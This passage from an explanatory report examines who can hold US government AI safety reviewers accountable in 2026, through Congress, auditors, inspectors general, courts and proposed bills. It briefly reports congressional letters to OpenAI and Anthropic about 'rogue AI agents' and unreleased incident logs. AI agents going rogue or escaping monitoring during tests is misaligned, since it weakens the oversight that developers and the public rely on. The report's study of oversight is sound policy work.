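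*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) applies a similar idea to published rankings. It assumes that a company privately tested a given number of versions, then calculates whether that could explain its lead over a rival. A lead that fails the test might still be real, and failing it doesn't mean the company hid anything. Articles about unpublished safety reviews need the same caution, since a researcher can show that selective publication would change her conclusion without knowing whether it happened.

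## Who can hold the reviewers to account when the public cannot see their work?

Legislators, auditors and judges can sometimes make an official explain a missing review, and some of them may read records that the public can't. Researchers can't demand an explanation, but they can estimate how much missing reviews might change their conclusions. In 2026 members of Congress wrote many letters about the government's handling of AI models and received very little public response. The one lawsuit over a decision to restrict a model ended before a judge ruled on it.

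### Four steps

An official is accountable to someone who can learn what the official decided, demand the reasons, judge whether those reasons are good enough, and impose a consequence if they aren't. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability similarly in 2007. The consequence can be an embarrassing hearing, a budget cut, or a court order cancelling the decision, for example.

Suppose CAISI finds that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, gives novices real help with viruses, and officials raise no objection to its release. If the public doesn't know that CAISI tested Heron, nobody will ask about it. If people know about the test but not the result, they can ask for reasons, and officials can answer that the review was "productive". If officials give their reasons but keep the criteria secret, an outsider can't tell whether they followed their own rules. Voters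 could still punish the officials, but would have to guess whether they deserved it.

Secrecy blocked public scrutiny at different stages in 2026. People learned about the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost immediately, because both models went offline, but they never learned the reasons for it. They learned that GPT-6 Astra had been reviewed only because OpenAI mentioned it.

Whether the public can hold the reviewers to account is a separate question from whether laboratories answer to the reviewers. Transformer complained in July that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and Hatheway argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Both are right, but Congress could give CAISI the power to block models and still let it use that power in secret. Most of the proposed reforms would make the laboratories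 more accountable but do little to hold the government's own reviewers to account.

### What Congress has tried

Congressional committees have the strongest formal powers. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, read classified material, publish what they find and cut an agency's budget. But the majority party normally controls subpoenas, so members of the minority can usually only request documents and testimony. Even a committee with a subpoena may have to spend years in court if the White House claims executive privilege.

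Congress doesn't seem to have subpoenaed any AI safety reviews in 2025 or 2026. Members mostly wrote letters. Senator Budd's June letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish had support from both parties, according to an early version of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six officials, including three cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff (letter, Office of Senator Schiff). The number of recipients suggests that it is hard to tell who is responsible for these decisions. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the senators wanted an answer within 30 days. They argued that if customers think a "black-box" government process can cut off American models without warning, some will switch to Chinese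 ones. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) notes that one of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He may therefore be able to see classified material that most of his colleagues can't. There doesn't seem to be a public reply to the letter.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it had measured in its DeepSeek evaluation the year before. If he is right, CAISI has continued to publish some reports while dropping a subject from them, which is much harder to notice than a complete halt.

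Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitors agents during tests. A similar group wrote to Anthropic that the company hadn't released the relevant logs from its own incidents. Nineteen members asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with both chief executives. When MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* appeared, neither executive had replied publicly, and the Speaker's office hadn't answered the outlet's questions.

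The Republican majority did hold a relevant hearing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 July, less than a month after Budd had asked him to let CAISI publish. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte asked him whether the centre had enough money, and Kratsios agreed that it could use more. The hearing would have been a good time to ask why the centre's reports had stopped.

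Congress will probably press harder from January 2027, when Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control of the committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's post that officials would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing." The plans it describes include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, chip exports and federal surveillance, which would reach the government's own model reviews only indirectly. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a single select committee on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. That matters here because the reviews involve the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House, which mostly answer to different committees. The House Oversight Committee and its Senate counterpart can investigate all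 four, but they also oversee the rest of the government.

### Auditors inside and outside the government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has a legal right to most agency records. It publishes most of its reports and can produce a restricted version when the material is classified. It can sue an agency that refuses access, although the president or the budget director can block the lawsuit for certain records, including some internal deliberations. The GAO can recommend changes but not order them.

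GAO's closest work on AI safety is its November 2026 report on chatbots and terrorist plans, but its investigators tested the companies' products, not the government's reviews. GAO doesn't seem to have published an audit of CAISI's testing or of the White House framework. A draft House bill would have had GAO examine how well federal agencies are adopting AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee can request an audit of the reviews without a new law.

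Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine. The Commerce Department's inspector general can read CAISI's records, subpoena documents from companies, and report to Congress and the public. Like GAO, an inspector general can't force an agency to change its decision. The president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. No inspector general seems to have published a report on CAISI's tests or on the instruction to stop publishing them. The White House offices that reportedly gave the instruction have no inspector general, so the Commerce Department's inspector general could examine only the department's side of the exchange.

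Private evaluators such as METR can't compel anyone to hand over records, and they often need the company's approval to publish. The Associated Press pointed out in November that the large AI companies can limit these evaluators' access or do without their work. No private auditor seems to have checked a government review.

### Who do CAISSI's staff answer to?

In the Associated Press' November story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, two former officials with knowledge of the discussions said the White House had recently asked officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story doesn't identify the office.

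The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure American leadership. It had said a little more in October, when an official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department were a reason to move the centre's leadership closer to the White House. According to CNA, three senior officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

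There is a decent case for the move. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to take Anthropic's models offline in June, and people who work closer to the president may get his attention more easily. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought the move could also bring the centre more money. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

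Secrecy makes the critics' worry more serious. If CAISSI published its report on Heron and the White House described it too favourably, anyone could compare the two. When the report is secret, a senator who receives a one-page summary has to trust whoever wrote it. An official could leave out the testers' main warning, and only the testers would know. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered one of the centre's findings, but outsiders would find such a change hard to detect.

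Cairncross's role makes this worse, because he was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing in June. Under the October plan, he would receive the centre's results, help decide what to do about them, and have a say in whether anyone else saw them.

The centre's leaders are also in a weak position to resist. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April, and his replacement lasted a few months. The acting director, who has another job, might well avoid an argument over a report after two such short tenures.

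### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Courts can do more than any of these bodies. A judge can read secret records in private, order an agency to release them, or cancel its decision. But a judge can act only when someone with a real stake sues, and only while there is still something to decide. Protect Democracy is suing under FOIA to get the records. Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, challenged the decision itself.

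Legion sued on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department's directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone to ensure it complied. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" for its business, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, and asked a judge to set the directive aside. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

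The government withdrew the directive on 30 June. Legion got its model back and dropped the case, so no court decided whether the directive was lawful. The government never had to justify the directive to a judge, and the public never learned the reasons for it.

Anthropic was better placed than Legion to sue, because it had received the government's letter and knew what its own tests showed, but it wasn't a party to Legion's case. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts over a separate decision to put it on a supply-chain blacklist, and it may reasonably have thought that negotiation would be quicker. This shows a general weakness of leaving accountability to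 the companies under review, which know the most about a decision but need the goodwill of the people who made it.

News accounts of the case also disagree about how much access Legion had to Fable 5. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, writes that before Legion sued, Anthropic had restored the model with nationality checks that cut off only Legion's Canadian developers. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, later swore that the company had no access at all until 30 June. Rothrock's account is probably better evidence, since he was there and could be prosecuted for lying, though he also had an interest in the case.

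### What the declarations allege

Rothrock's statement is one of several that Protect Democracy filed to support its request for a quick release of records. These statements are evidence, not findings, and no judge is known to have ruled on whether they are correct. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) describes the June shutdown and its effects on his company. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Hendrix, 2026) is by the editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) is by the Protect Democracy employee who sent the requests.

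| Alleged harm | Basis for it | What nobody has established |
|---|---|---|
| Legion lost Fable 5 for 18 days without notice | Rothrock's own experience | Little, apart from the conflict with Thubron's account |
| The loss set Legion back against its competitors | Rothrock's judgement | How much business it lost, if any |
| Legion can't tell which models are safe to build on | Rothrock's account of his planning | Whether the secret framework lets officials suspend a model |
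| Some competitors may have privileged early access | Press reports of about 100 approved organisations | Whether any of them competes with Legion |
| Reporters can't check whether officials favoured insiders | Hendrix's experience as an editor | Whether any favouritism occurred |
| Congress would debate an expiring cybersecurity law without the records | El-Mallawany's prediction | Whether the records would have changed a vote |

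Rothrock is most convincing about what happened to him. He found out about the directive in the middle of a working day, when Fable 5 stopped responding to him and two of his engineers, with four large projects under way. He is less convincing about the damage. Legion's lawsuit used the word "existential", which looks like an exaggeration in hindsight. No Legion product went offline, because the company hadn't yet launched one that depended on Fable 5, and he doesn't give a figure for lost sales.

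His stronger argument is about planning. Legion tunes its software to each model's behaviour, so switching models delays it by weeks. He has to decide whether to move engineers from a very small team onto backup systems in case the government switches off another model, and whether to keep hiring Canadians, since the June directive didn't distinguish allies from adversaries. Rothrock says that a business can plan around strict rules if it can see them. Test scores wouldn't help him much with these decisions. He needs the criteria, which are also the hardest part of a review to justify keeping secret.

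Hendrix worries that secret dealings between the government and very rich companies create a risk of corruption. He says explicitly that he is not claiming favouritism has occurred, only that reporters can't find out whether it has. This is a fair description of the problem, and the same secrecy also prevents officials who have done nothing wrong from proving it.

El-Mallawany wanted the records before 30 September, when parts of the cybersecurity law were due to expire. The government's letter withholding them came a month after that, so the delay she predicted happened. The delay's effect on the debate in Congress is unknown.

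### Parliaments in Britain and Australia

British select committees can call for people, papers and records, and they publish most of the evidence they receive. But they can't force ministers to attend, and civil servants give evidence on their ministers' behalf. The Intelligence and Security Committee can read secret material from the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports.

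No British inquiry seems to have obtained an unpublished UK AISI review in 2025 or 2026. The closest examples are the January 2026 parliamentary question about early access to models, which the minister declined to answer fully, and Andy Burnham's committee appearance in November, when he cited the institute's letter to him. In both cases the government chose what to disclose. Burnham disclosed more than the minister did, but he did so voluntarily.

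The Australian Senate can order the government to produce documents. Governments there often lack a Senate majority, so they can't always vote such an order down. But ministers frequently refuse by claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest, and the Senate rarely does much more than criticise them. No Australian inquiry from 2025 or 2026 seems to have sought an unpublished AI safety review.

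### Proposed remedies

None of the main federal proposals has become law. H.R. 9363, a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, twice its current budget, passed the House Science Committee unanimously in the summer of 2026. Obernolte, who wrote the bill, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that no bill from the package had reached the House floor.

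The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is aimed at AI companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk plans, incident reports and independent audits among the bill's requirements. The auditors would need a licence, which the government could revoke if their work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach and campaigns for it. Even Fathom wants changes to give the government ways to make companies fix problems early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

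Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

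In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Nothing in the public accounts of the accord indicates that an auditor who finds that a company has ignored its own safeguards must tell anyone outside the company.

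More simply, the government itself could publish a short summary of every review when the model goes on sale, and the full report after a fixed delay unless someone justified a longer one. No pending bill seems to require either. The five senators' request for an unclassified explanation with a classified annex is similar to a summary, but it concerned general policy, not individual models.

The table tests each proposal on whether it would make the *government's* reviewers more accountable.

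| Remedy and status in December 2026 | Learn what they decided | Demand reasons | Judge the reasons | Impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent legal basis for CAISI: passed in committee | Only if the law requires publication | Easier, since Congress would have set its duties | No change | Congress could cut its budget, as it can now |
| FRONTIER Act: under revision | Mostly covers companies | Mostly covers companies | Gives outsiders audits to compare with the government's view | For companies and auditors only |
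| Auditors under the White House accord: voluntary | No | No | Only if the auditors publish | No |
| Summary of every government review: no bill | Yes, at launch | In brief | Yes, if it includes the criteria | No |
| Full report after a delay: no bill | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes | Often too late to change the decision |

The summary and the delayed report work best together. If a summary disclosed that CAISI had tested Heron in March and found a problem that the laboratory didn't fix before launch, a committee could ask questions while the answers still mattered. The full report would later show whether the summary had been honest, so officials who expected its release would have a good reason to be accurate. Neither document would impose a consequence, so a committee, a court or voters would have to act on what they learned.

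Public tests would also help outsiders judge the government's reasons. In an August essay that Hendrix cites, Jake Taylor, who helped establish CAISI, argued for standard testing tools that anyone can use. He thinks the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs the risk of showing them to adversaries. Contamination would limit which questions the government could publish, but an outsider with the same tools could at least check whether an official's claim about a released model was plausible.

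A legal duty to publish isn't enough without a way to enforce it. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must by law post its annual reports online. In 2026 it restricted them to people with a Defense Department access card, including reports that had been public for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the documents. The office had also lost about 74% of its staff after a cost-cutting order. Two senior Democrats wrote to the defence secretary to demand an explanation, much as members of Congress have done about CAISI. A law on AI reviews would be stronger if it let any member of the public sue over a missing summary, as FOIA already does when an agency misses its deadline.
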